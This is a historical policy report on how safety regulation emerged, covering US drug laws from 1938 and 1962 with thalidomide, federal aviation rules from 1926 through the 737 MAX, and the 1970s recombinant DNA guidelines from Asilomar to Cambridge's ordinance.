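A recent critique, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, blames this haste for decades of reliance on animal tests, which it calls poor predictors of human reactions. As Cavers summarizes it, the statute required safety investigations but named no species, so the reliance on animals probably came as much from later practice as from the text. In this case, however, Ballentine reports that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the solvent was toxic.

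### Whether the disaster caused the law

Political scientists call this kind of story a tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event shows the public the harm an unregulated market can do, voters protest, and politicians pass a law. The usual alternative is capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation they want. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines the tragedy narrative through the 1938 Act, using the files of the FDA, the congressional committees, the AMA and Copeland.

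Regulatory capture does not explain this case well. Cavers considered whether the better firms might have welcomed strict rules that hurt their cheaper rivals, but concluded that they feared the burdens more than they valued the advantage. Some of them did come to favour FDA control of advertising.

The evidence that the tragedy shaped the Act is strongest for the Act's contents. None of the earlier bills included premarket review, and Cavers says the deaths were directly responsible for it. He thought the poisoning might well have happened even if Congress had passed the original 1933 bill, although officials would then have had a proper reason to seize the drug. Cavers admitted he was a biased judge, but as an author of that bill, he had little reason to concede that it might not have prevented the deaths.

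It is harder to say whether the deaths caused Congress to act in 1938. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) credits the crisis with pushing the bill into law, and Ballentine says it hastened passage. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason in those five years to doubt that some law would pass, and both chambers had already approved versions. On that evidence, the disaster sped up, perhaps by a year or two, a law that was likely anyway.

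The deaths also did little to settle the older disputes. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. The House committee then gave the apple growers part of what they wanted by including a clause that let any federal district court block a regulation nationwide. Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace wrote that keeping the 1906 law would be better than passing the bill with that clause. The conference committee softened the clause, and the House agreed on 13 June over the protests of members from apple-growing areas.

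FDA officials had to work to turn the deaths into a licensing rule. According to Whittington's review of Carpenter's book, early press reports played down the story as one about Black patients in the South taking a treatment for venereal disease. Wallace then distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat. Officials used the publicity to argue for government licensing of every new drug. Commissioner Walter Campbell's published statement also mentioned earlier deaths and blindness from dinitrophenol, another recently introduced drug. Those cases had not led to a law.

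The evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion, which is that the poisoning supplied the premarket rule and that officials were ready to use it.

### Thalidomide

The next test of the 1938 system was thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and the company promoted it for morning sickness. It was sold in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, and advertised as completely safe. Taken early in pregnancy, it stopped the embryo's limbs from forming and damaged eyes, ears and internal organs. In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz linked it to the malformations, and the company withdrew it that month.

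Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, and caused many more deaths in the womb, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. West Germany had no effective drug law at the time.

In the United States, the manufacturer's licensee applied to the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly ruled its safety evidence incomplete, which prevented automatic approval after 60 days. The drug was still under review when the news arrived from Germany. The usual count of affected American children is 17.

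West Germany had roughly 55 million people and the United States 180 million, so about 90 children per million people were affected in West Germany and about 0.1 per million in the United States. At the West German rate, more than 16,000 American children would have been affected. The countries differed in other ways, since West Germans took a lot of medicines and could buy this one over the counter, but even a tenth of their rate would have meant 1,600 affected American children.

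The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide and might eventually have approved it. On this view, the review protected American children because it took long enough for the drug's harm to appear in other countries, not because the agency detected the danger. This is a fair objection to the claim that American testing was superior, but it still supports premarket review, because a regulator that could act only after sale would have started its inquiries when the drug was already in pharmacies.

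News of the malformations also spread slowly. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a profile of the American children's heart specialist, reports that she heard about them from a student in January 1962, two months after the German withdrawal, and went to Europe to investigate.

The scandal also exposed a gap in the 1938 law, which barely regulated the distribution of drugs to doctors for experimental use. The American company had been distributing thalidomide this way. Patients could receive an unapproved drug in a trial that officials had never examined.

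### The 1962 amendments and Britain's response

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. His main complaint was that companies charged high prices for slightly altered drugs and exaggerated what the drugs did. Both chambers passed the amendments unanimously in 1962, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide.

Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it just because the FDA had not objected. They also had to submit plans for clinical trials, which the agency could change or stop. The rule on trials addressed the gap that thalidomide had exposed, but the effectiveness rule addressed a different problem, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. The disaster behind the 1938 Act had shaped that law's remedy, whereas thalidomide mostly gave Kefauver the votes for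 the effectiveness rule. The change was also less abrupt than the statute suggests, because the FDA had already begun weighing drugs' benefits against their risks under the 1938 Act, over industry objections.

British doctors prescribed thalidomide widely from 1958 to 1961, according to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*. Before then, the government had worried mainly about what new drugs cost the National Health Service, and had avoided even cost controls that might upset a strong export industry, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*. After the thalidomide disaster, ministers set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. Manufacturers agreed to submit new products to it, but no law required them to. Binding oversight came with the Medicines Act of 1968, whose licensing system started in 1971, ten years after the drug's withdrawal.

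The committee also introduced the yellow card, a form on which doctors report suspected side effects. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) traces such warnings back about 170 years, to letters that clinicians sent to medical journals. The yellow card gave doctors a permanent office to send them to. It addresses harms that premarket review cannot catch because they appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx, for example, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after evidence that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

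### What the 1962 rules cost

New chemical entities fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman, an economist, asked how much of that fall came from the law. He assumed that companies aim for a stock of drugs that depends on the size of the market, and each year close part of the gap between that target and the drugs they already have. He fitted this equation to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962:

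new drugs in a year = −2,990 + 471.4 × log(prescriptions) + 45.6 × log(spending on doctors) − 0.672 × (new drugs introduced since 1945)

The first two measures are three-year averages centred two years earlier, because developing a drug took about two years. The last coefficient implies that companies closed roughly two thirds of the gap each year. When Peltzman put in the figures for the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was 25 a year lower, a shortfall of about 200 drugs over eight years, and he attributed the whole drop to the amendments.

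The weak point of Peltzman's estimate is the starting level. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. In Peltzman's equation, that fall is the low point of a cycle, and a recovery would have followed. If 27 was instead the new normal, the law reduced new drugs by about 11 a year, less than half his estimate. He estimated four numbers from fifteen observations, which are too few to tell firmly which is right.

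A comparison with Britain gives some independent support. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61 but 0.52 in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. The FDA and others argued that research opportunities had declined, but that should have affected British companies too. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the law's effect, since British firms also developed drugs for the American market. Britain's new committee may also have slowed introductions there.

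Having fewer new drugs does no harm if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman weighed the useful drugs lost against the money saved on ineffective ones. He measured both by consumer surplus, the difference between what a drug is worth to buyers and what they pay, and found a net loss equal to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) puts his estimate of the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year. One weakness of this method is that it infers a drug's worth from what people buy, when the law was meant to protect buyers who could not judge drugs. Peltzman reached the same conclusion when he used expert ratings instead.

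His article leaves out safety, which he treated in a separate book, so its total doesn't count any disasters the trial rules may have prevented. The harm from one such disaster could be large compared with the annual loss he estimated.

Economists and officials disputed the findings from the start. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the article in the same journal. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's site reported that policymakers received such studies very coolly. As evidence for regulation, it noted that companies made bigger claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States.

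By the 1980s critics were using "drug lag" for what this report calls delay. A 1985 Cato Institute article put the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at $24 million, 10 to 20 times the early 1960s level, and reported that development times had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. The amendments can't account for all of that increase, which also reflects inflation and changes in the science.

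In 1992 Congress responded to the complaint about delay with a law under which companies pay fees to help fund the FDA's reviews and the agency works to deadlines. The law kept the effectiveness rule. Opponents objected that the fees would make the agency too dependent on the companies it regulates, according to Harvard Magazine.

More recent evidence comes from cases where the FDA lowered barriers to approval. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan finds that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 brought more competitors and lower prices. It also weakened the incentive to invent new drugs, but he estimates that consumers gained more than they lost. He calculates that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Both results suggest that delay can deprive people of large benefits, though neither isolates the effect of the 1962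 effectiveness rule. The number of new drugs clearly fell after 1962, but estimates of how much of the decline the law caused, and how much the lost drugs were worth, still depend heavily on Peltzman's assumptions.

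## Civil aviation: federal rules requested by the industry

Aircraft makers and airlines spent about five years in the 1920s asking for a federal law, roughly as long as drug companies spent resisting a stronger one in the 1930s. In December 1921 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, wrote to a congressman that no other industry was in favour of "having itself regulated by the federal government" (quoted in Johnson 2011, *Taking Off*, a history of American aviation policy between the wars).

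### How early the rules came

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. The first scheduled airline opened in Florida in 1914 and carried about 1,200 passengers across Tampa Bay before it closed four months later. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, 22 years after the first flight and 12 years after the first scheduled airline opened.

European countries regulated civil aviation before the United States did. Britain began requiring airworthiness certificates and pilot licences in the spring of 1919, a few months before the first daily flights between London and Paris. Its regulatory lag, counted from the start of that service, was therefore slightly negative. In October 1919 the Paris Convention set common rules for flights between its member countries, including certificates for aircraft and crews. Britain passed a fuller Air Navigation Act in 1920, and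 Soviet Russia issued a decree on flying in January 1921. The United States signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it.

Hardly any Americans were flying as passengers when the law passed in 1926. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts the number that year at under 6,000. *The Transportation Industries, 1889-1946* (Barger, 1951) gives 1.1 million passenger-miles on domestic airlines for 1926 and 480 million for 1938. Monthly figures in a federal table, *Historical Air Traffic Data*, add up to about 60 million passengers for 1959. Those in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *December 2025 U.S. Airline Traffic Data Down 2.6%* (2026) add up to 983 million for 2024, the highest year so far, and 972 million for 2025.

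| Law | Passengers on US airlines | Share of the 2024 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Under 6,000 | 0.0006% |
| Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | A little over 1 million | 0.1% |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | 60 million (1959) | 6% |

Even aviation's third major law came when traffic was only about 6% of its peak, while the first steamboat law that worked came at 72%. Licensing became compulsory only in 1927, but counting from a later date makes little difference, because the 173,000 passengers of 1929 were only 0.02% of the 2024 figure.

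### Why companies wanted federal rules

After the First World War the government sold thousands of surplus military planes cheaply. Pilots who had left the army flew them from town to town, performing stunts and selling rides. Nobody licensed these barnstormers or inspected their planes, and their crashes killed passengers and sometimes spectators. By the mid-1920s many towns had banned flying circuses.

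Airlines had to sell tickets to people who knew flying mainly from these shows. In July 1921, Hoover told a meeting of manufacturers, engineers and insurance underwriters that inspection and pilot licences would stop civil aviation from "getting into bad repute". More than fifty executives petitioned the president that year for federal leadership. Manufacturers hoped that airworthiness certificates would drive unsafe designs off the market. They also had a commercial interest, since old military planes competed with the new ones they were struggling to sell.

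Airlines at the time also had no liability cover, according to the Coolidge Foundation, and insurers could not easily price the risk without records. *Policies of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* urged aviation companies and insurers to work with the government on statistics that would let insurers set rates.

Companies also feared that each state would write its own rules. A pilot flying from New York to Chicago might then have needed a separate licence for each state on the route.

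Pilots flying at night needed beacons and emergency landing fields, and EBSCO's *Air Commerce Act Creates a Federal Airways System* explains that the airlines were too small and financially shaky to maintain them. Hoover argued that no airline would pay for a beacon that its competitors could use for free, whereas a railway company could keep rivals off its own track. He thought the federal government should provide beacons for aircraft as it provided lighthouses for ships, and that cities should build airports as they built docks.

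The most urgent reason was the mail. Airlines could not profit from passengers alone. In February 1925 Congress let the Post Office hand its airmail routes to private companies, which could keep up to 80% of the revenue from the mail they carried. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Now Boarding* (2026), the companies that became United and American were among those that received contracts in April 1926. The 1925 law contained no safety rules, so private firms were about to carry the US mail in planes that no official had inspected.

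Along with safety rules, the industry therefore wanted routes lit at public expense and a steady income from the Post Office. This help gave American airlines good reason to accept inspectors. European governments went further and subsidized their airlines directly. Britain tried to do without subsidies, but agreed to them in March 1921 after its two largest carriers suspended their Channel flights because they could not compete with subsidized French airlines.

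### Who opposed the law

Members of Congress introduced several aviation bills between 1921 and 1925, but all of them failed, probably more from indifference than hostility. Few voters flew, so Congress heard from an interest group rather than the public.

Defenders of states' rights opposed federal rules, fearing they would take over powers belonging to the states, and governors and city officials wanted to license pilots themselves. John Nelson, a congressman from Wisconsin, charged that an "aircraft trust" was behind the legislation. Other critics thought private companies should build the airways, as the railways had built their lines.

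The airmail law drew attention to the gap in safety rules, and a dispute about military aviation added pressure. General Billy Mitchell of the Army was campaigning for a single department to run all military and civil flying. Coolidge responded by appointing a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, the board recommended keeping military and civil aviation separate, with the Department of Commerce inspecting aircraft and licensing pilots. The board reported in December 1925, and the Air Commerce Act passed within six months.

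No single disaster prompted the Act, though many people had already died. Johnson reports that only eight of the first forty pilots the Post Office hired were alive eight years later, and that a sixth of its pilots died in 1920 alone. The press focused on how reliably the mail arrived. The dead were employees who had accepted a dangerous job, and they died one or two at a time, which may be why their deaths caused no outcry like those over the *Moselle* or Elixir Sulfanilamide.

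### What the first rules required

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* gave the Secretary of Commerce power over aircraft, the people who flew and repaired them, and air traffic, and made him responsible for finding the causes of crashes. Secretary Herbert Hoover gave the work to a new Aeronautics Branch under William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and former army flight instructor who had drafted much of the law. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes the regulations MacCracken issued on 31 December 1926.

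Any aircraft flying in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence and an identification number. Before registering a new plane, officials could demand its design, the design calculations, and details of its materials and construction. They could also require inspections once it was in service. The Branch inspected its first plane, a Stinson Detroiter, on 7 December 1926. In March 1927 it issued the first type certificate, for the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane. A type certificate approves a design so that a manufacturer can build copies of it.

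Pilots needed a private or commercial licence, and mechanics needed a licence to repair engines, airframes or both. Applicants for a pilot's licence took written, flying and medical tests. At first only commercial pilots needed solo flying experience, but the Branch later required ten solo hours of private pilots. The FAA records that the Branch had appointed 57 doctors as medical examiners by February 1927. MacCracken took pilot's licence number one after Orville Wright and Charles Lindbergh declined it.

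**Traffic.** The rules set safe altitudes and ways of avoiding collisions. They applied to every aircraft, whether or not it needed a licence.

The Act required the Secretary to investigate accidents and publish their causes. But the Branch kept its findings on individual crashes secret until 1931, when the football coach Knute Rockne died in an airliner crash in Kansas and the public demanded an explanation.

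Anyone who broke the rules faced a $500 penalty, and officials could seize an offending owner's aircraft until he paid. They could also suspend a licence, although the holder had a right to a prompt public hearing.

Owners, pilots and mechanics had until 1 May 1927 to apply, and those who applied in time could carry on as before until July. The Act also left a large gap. An aircraft needed registering only if it flew in interstate or foreign commerce, and its pilot needed a federal licence only if the aircraft was registered. The rules therefore covered the companies that had asked for them, but not some of the people who had given flying its bad name. A barnstormer who stayed inside one state could go on selling rides in an uninspected plane unless the state stopped him.

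The rules don't seem to have held the industry back. The U.S. Census Bureau reports 2,740 aircraft in 1927 and 9,922 in 1929. But Lindbergh's flight to Paris in May 1927 also set off a rush of investment, and some of the increase may be owners joining the register, so the figures can't show that regulation helped.

### How much safer flying became, and why

According to federal statistics, roughly 28 passengers died per 100 million passenger-miles on domestic airlines in 1930, 4.5 in 1938 and 1.2 in 1946. Multiplying those rates by Barger's traffic figures gives about 20 deaths in 1930, 22 in 1938 and 70 in 1946. As on the western rivers, the death rate per mile fell but the number of deaths did not.

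The passenger death rate has since dropped much further. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter hit a regional jet near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard in the deadliest American airline accident since 2001. Sixty of the dead were airline passengers, about one for every 16 million people who flew on US airlines that year. American airlines now fly more than a trillion passenger-miles a year, so those deaths come to about 0.005 per 100 million passenger-miles.

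It is much harder to say how much of this improvement came from regulation. Unlike steamboats, aviation has no baseline from before the law, because American airlines hardly existed then and Barger's traffic series starts in the year of the Act.

Aircraft also improved greatly over the same years. Between the wars, fabric-covered biplanes that struggled to reach 100 miles per hour gave way to metal monoplanes several times faster. Jet engines, which fail far less often than piston engines, came later. Airlines would have wanted these improvements even without inspectors, but the government contributed to some of them. Its research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, developed equipment to keep ice off wings. The Aeronautics Branch finished lighting the route across the continent in January 1929 and was soon running radio beacons that pilots used to stay on course. This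 was public spending on safety rather than rules backed by penalties, so counting only regulation understates what the government did.

The Rockne crash shows how regulation and engineering both helped bring in better planes. Investigators suspected that the Fokker's wooden wing had failed, and the Branch temporarily barred planes of that type from carrying passengers. The ban made the old planes harder to sell and gave airlines a strong reason to buy the better metal ones that engineers designed.

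In 1934 the Roosevelt administration cancelled the airmail contracts over alleged collusion and briefly had the army fly the mail. Twelve army pilots died. They were flying in a harsh winter on routes that the airlines' pilots knew well, and many had little practice in flying by instruments. The deaths suggest that skill and equipment, which licensing encourages, mattered for safety, but the weather was too bad to conclude much more.

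The most defensible conclusion is that regulation contributed, along with public investment and better machines, and that no available evidence measures its share.

### Later reforms still followed crashes

Aviation had a safety institution early but still followed the pattern seen in steamboats and medicines. In May 1935 Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico died in an airliner crash in Missouri. The Department of Commerce investigated and blamed the airline. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland, who was also steering the drug bill, blamed the Department's navigation aids, which meant the Department had investigated an accident it may have helped cause.

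The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created an Air Safety Board to investigate accidents independently. In 1940 Roosevelt abolished the board and moved its work to the new Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. The 1938 Act put routes and fares under federal control, which lasted until 1978.

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Controllers did not keep planes apart in that airspace, and the pilots were responsible for seeing each other. Congress began spending more on air traffic control but did not pass a larger reform until 1958. On 20 May that year a military jet hit an airliner over Maryland, and the next day Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a new agency to control civil and military traffic together. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, almost 26 months after the Grand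 Canyon collision but only 95 days after the one in Maryland.

The 1958 Act made the new Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responsible for safety rules and left investigations with the Civil Aeronautics Board. The National Transportation Safety Board took over investigations in 1967. It became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, which completed the separation of investigator from regulator 49 years after the first Act. The board can find the FAA at fault but can only recommend changes.

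Other countries adopted similar arrangements through the Chicago Convention, which 52 states signed in December 1944. It replaced the Paris Convention and led to the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose standards member states apply through their own regulators. Under those standards, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) reviews Waqar Zaidi's history of hopes for international control of aviation and atomic energy, and recommends such histories to people now considering how to govern AI.

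### The 737 MAX and work delegated to the manufacturer

Aviation's regulators have been close to the industry from the start. The 1926 Act required the Secretary of Commerce to "foster air commerce" as well as regulate it. MacCracken returned to private practice in 1929, and the next year he chaired meetings at which large airlines discussed how to divide the airmail routes. Most of the contracts went to three companies, and smaller operators complained. When a Senate committee investigated, MacCracken refused to testify and Congress held him in contempt.

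The same Act let the Secretary accept inspection reports from qualified people who worked for the manufacturers. This was reasonable, since a small agency cannot check every calculation behind an aircraft, and the engineers who know a design best usually work for the company that makes it. The FAA relied on such people for decades while death rates fell. For much of that time it chose them individually, but under a system it adopted in 2005, approved companies could select and manage the employees who acted for the agency.

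Boeing's 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this system. The plane's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could make the plane dive repeatedly while the pilots fought it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It also made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the plane did not know this when they approved it.

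On 5 October 2018, a new American law encouraged the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States, whose regulator had certified it, on 13 March.

Delegation was not the only failure, since Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company can also deceive an agency that does its own checking, but an agency that has delegated much of the technical work has fewer people who could notice. Congress accepted part of that argument in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf.

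The argument about Boeing continued after the MAX returned to service. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not trained and supervised its workers adequately, and that the FAA's inspections had failed to deal with repeated lapses in the company's paperwork. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless gave Boeing back limited power to issue final airworthiness certificates for some of its own planes. The agency had taken that power away for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In October it let Boeing raise MAX production from 38 to 42 a month.

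The collision near Washington in January 2025 raised a different problem, because it involved airspace that the FAA ran itself. In March 2025 the Safety Board used data the FAA already had to report 15,214 occasions since October 2021 on which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport. In January 2026 the Board faulted the agency for putting a helicopter route so near a runway's approach path and for failing to act on the evidence of danger. A century after the first federal rules, the FAA had the staff and legal power to move the helicopters, but it did so only after the fatal collision.

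## Recombinant DNA: research rules before products

Federal inspection of American aviation began when airlines carried a few thousand passengers a year. Rules for recombinant DNA came at an even earlier stage, when the technique was still a research tool with no products for sale. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher uses enzymes to cut a stretch of DNA from one organism and join it to a vector, a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The researcher then puts the vector into a host, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium copies the foreign gene as it multiplies and may also make the protein the gene codes for, such as human insulin.

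### A telephone call and a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object that a bacterium able to live in the human gut might end up carrying tumour genes. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg asked other scientists for their views and postponed the *E. coli* work in the autumn. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, after these events.

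Nobody was known to have fallen ill from such an experiment, and the evidence on SV40 was fairly reassuring, because millions of people had received the virus in contaminated early polio vaccines without any visible rise in cancer. But Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Many of the people now working with viruses were biochemists who thought of them as chemical reagents. Laboratory workers still sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them.

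By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and put the result into *E. coli*. After Boyer described the work at a conference that June, scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Paul Berg to do so. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and the other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself.

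The letter also called for an international meeting and asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which NIH did on 7 October 1974. There was no penalty for breaking the pause, but the National Library of Medicine reports that scientists observed it universally. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, says only that they generally did.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

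The participants disagreed about how dangerous the work was. One panel proposed an elaborate classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which panel members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the panel's restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, won wide support for biological containment, which meant crippling the bacteria and vectors so they would not survive outside the laboratory.

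On the third evening, lawyers described how an injured worker might sue, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over laboratory rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. In her case study of the conference, Katja Grace also lists legal liability and the risk of future legislation among the circumstances to consider. The organizers wrote a statement overnight. When Berg called for a vote just before lunch on the last day, only four or five people opposed the statement, including Watson and Cohen.

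The final text, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in June 1975. Its two principles were that researchers should make containment part of an experiment's design and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Protection should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved. Most work could resume, but researchers should not yet clone toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

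The NIH committee first met on 28 February, the day after the conference, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Binding oversight therefore began either that day or on 23 June 1976, when NIH issued full guidelines.

### How the guidelines worked

When NIH (1976) announced the guidelines, it said they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Scientists had to find the right combination on two scales for each experiment, as Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. Maxine Singer had helped organize Asilomar.

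Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. P3 laboratories kept their air pressure below that of the surrounding building, so that air leaked in rather than out. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 used K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain or its vector until no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 systems were EK2 systems that had also passed tests in animals.

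The table gives the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher breaks up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing what each one does.

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
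| Primates, including humans | P4, or P3 with EK3 | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |

The ranking was based on guesses about which DNA was most likely to hide a virus that could infect people. Researchers could lower the requirement by one step if they first purified a fragment to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes. At the start of 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so researchers could do shotgun work on human DNA only in the few P4 laboratories.

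The guidelines ruled out six kinds of experiment. These included cloning the genes for botulinum toxin or snake venom, releasing an engineered organism into the environment, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product. The committee could make exceptions to the 10-litre limit.

Scientists applying for a grant had to estimate the hazard and certify that they had the right facilities. A biohazard committee at their own institution checked the equipment, and the outside scientists who reviewed the grant checked the hazard estimate. Unresolved disagreements went to NIH. Violators could lose federal money. In 1981 NIH withdrew part of the funding of Martin Cline, a University of California doctor who had put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval.

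Some scientists objected to the arrangement. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in one agency both funding and regulating the research. The Department of Commerce had the same problem with aviation, which it had to both promote and regulate. Fredrickson accepted the overlap because scientists already trusted NIH panels and he could revise guidelines much faster than Congress could amend a law.

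### Private firms and the failed bills

The 1976 guidelines bound only NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the researchers they funded, but a company using its own money could ignore them. According to the National Library of Medicine's account, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. But *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a brief written for Congress, describes most companies' compliance as voluntary. Johnson is probably right, since the bills before Congress would have had little purpose if private work had already been covered. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee paper, describes one of these bills as a two-year measure to extend NIH's safety requirements to all research, public and private.

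According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have gone much further, creating a federal commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Committees in both chambers approved one, but neither chamber ever held a floor vote.

Universities helped the bills gain momentum but also contributed to their failure. They wanted a federal law that would override local rules, much as airlines had wanted one licence in place of many. Harvard lobbied for such a clause, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the wording. Two senior House members, Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers, then worked from rival drafts. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s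 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) attributes the failure of Kennedy's legislation partly to animosity between the two House chairmen handling it.

Meanwhile the evidence was changing. The science reporter Walter Sullivan wrote that some of the people who first raised the alarm now believed the work was safe and were lobbying against the strictest provisions. Kennedy postponed action in September 1977, and by the following year NIH was preparing to loosen its own rules. The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings had revived a stalled drug bill in 1937, but no laboratory accident revived the recombinant DNA bills. A much milder bill in 1980, which would only have required private firms to notify the government of their work, also failed.

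### What Cambridge did

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also appointed a board of residents to study the question. Cambridge Day reports that the board included a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and that none of its members had done biological research.

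According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. It concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council passed them on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every experiment in the city, whoever funded it. Violators could face fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The city banned work needing stricter containment than P3 with EK2, and set up its own committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge still needed the committee's approval to use the lower level.

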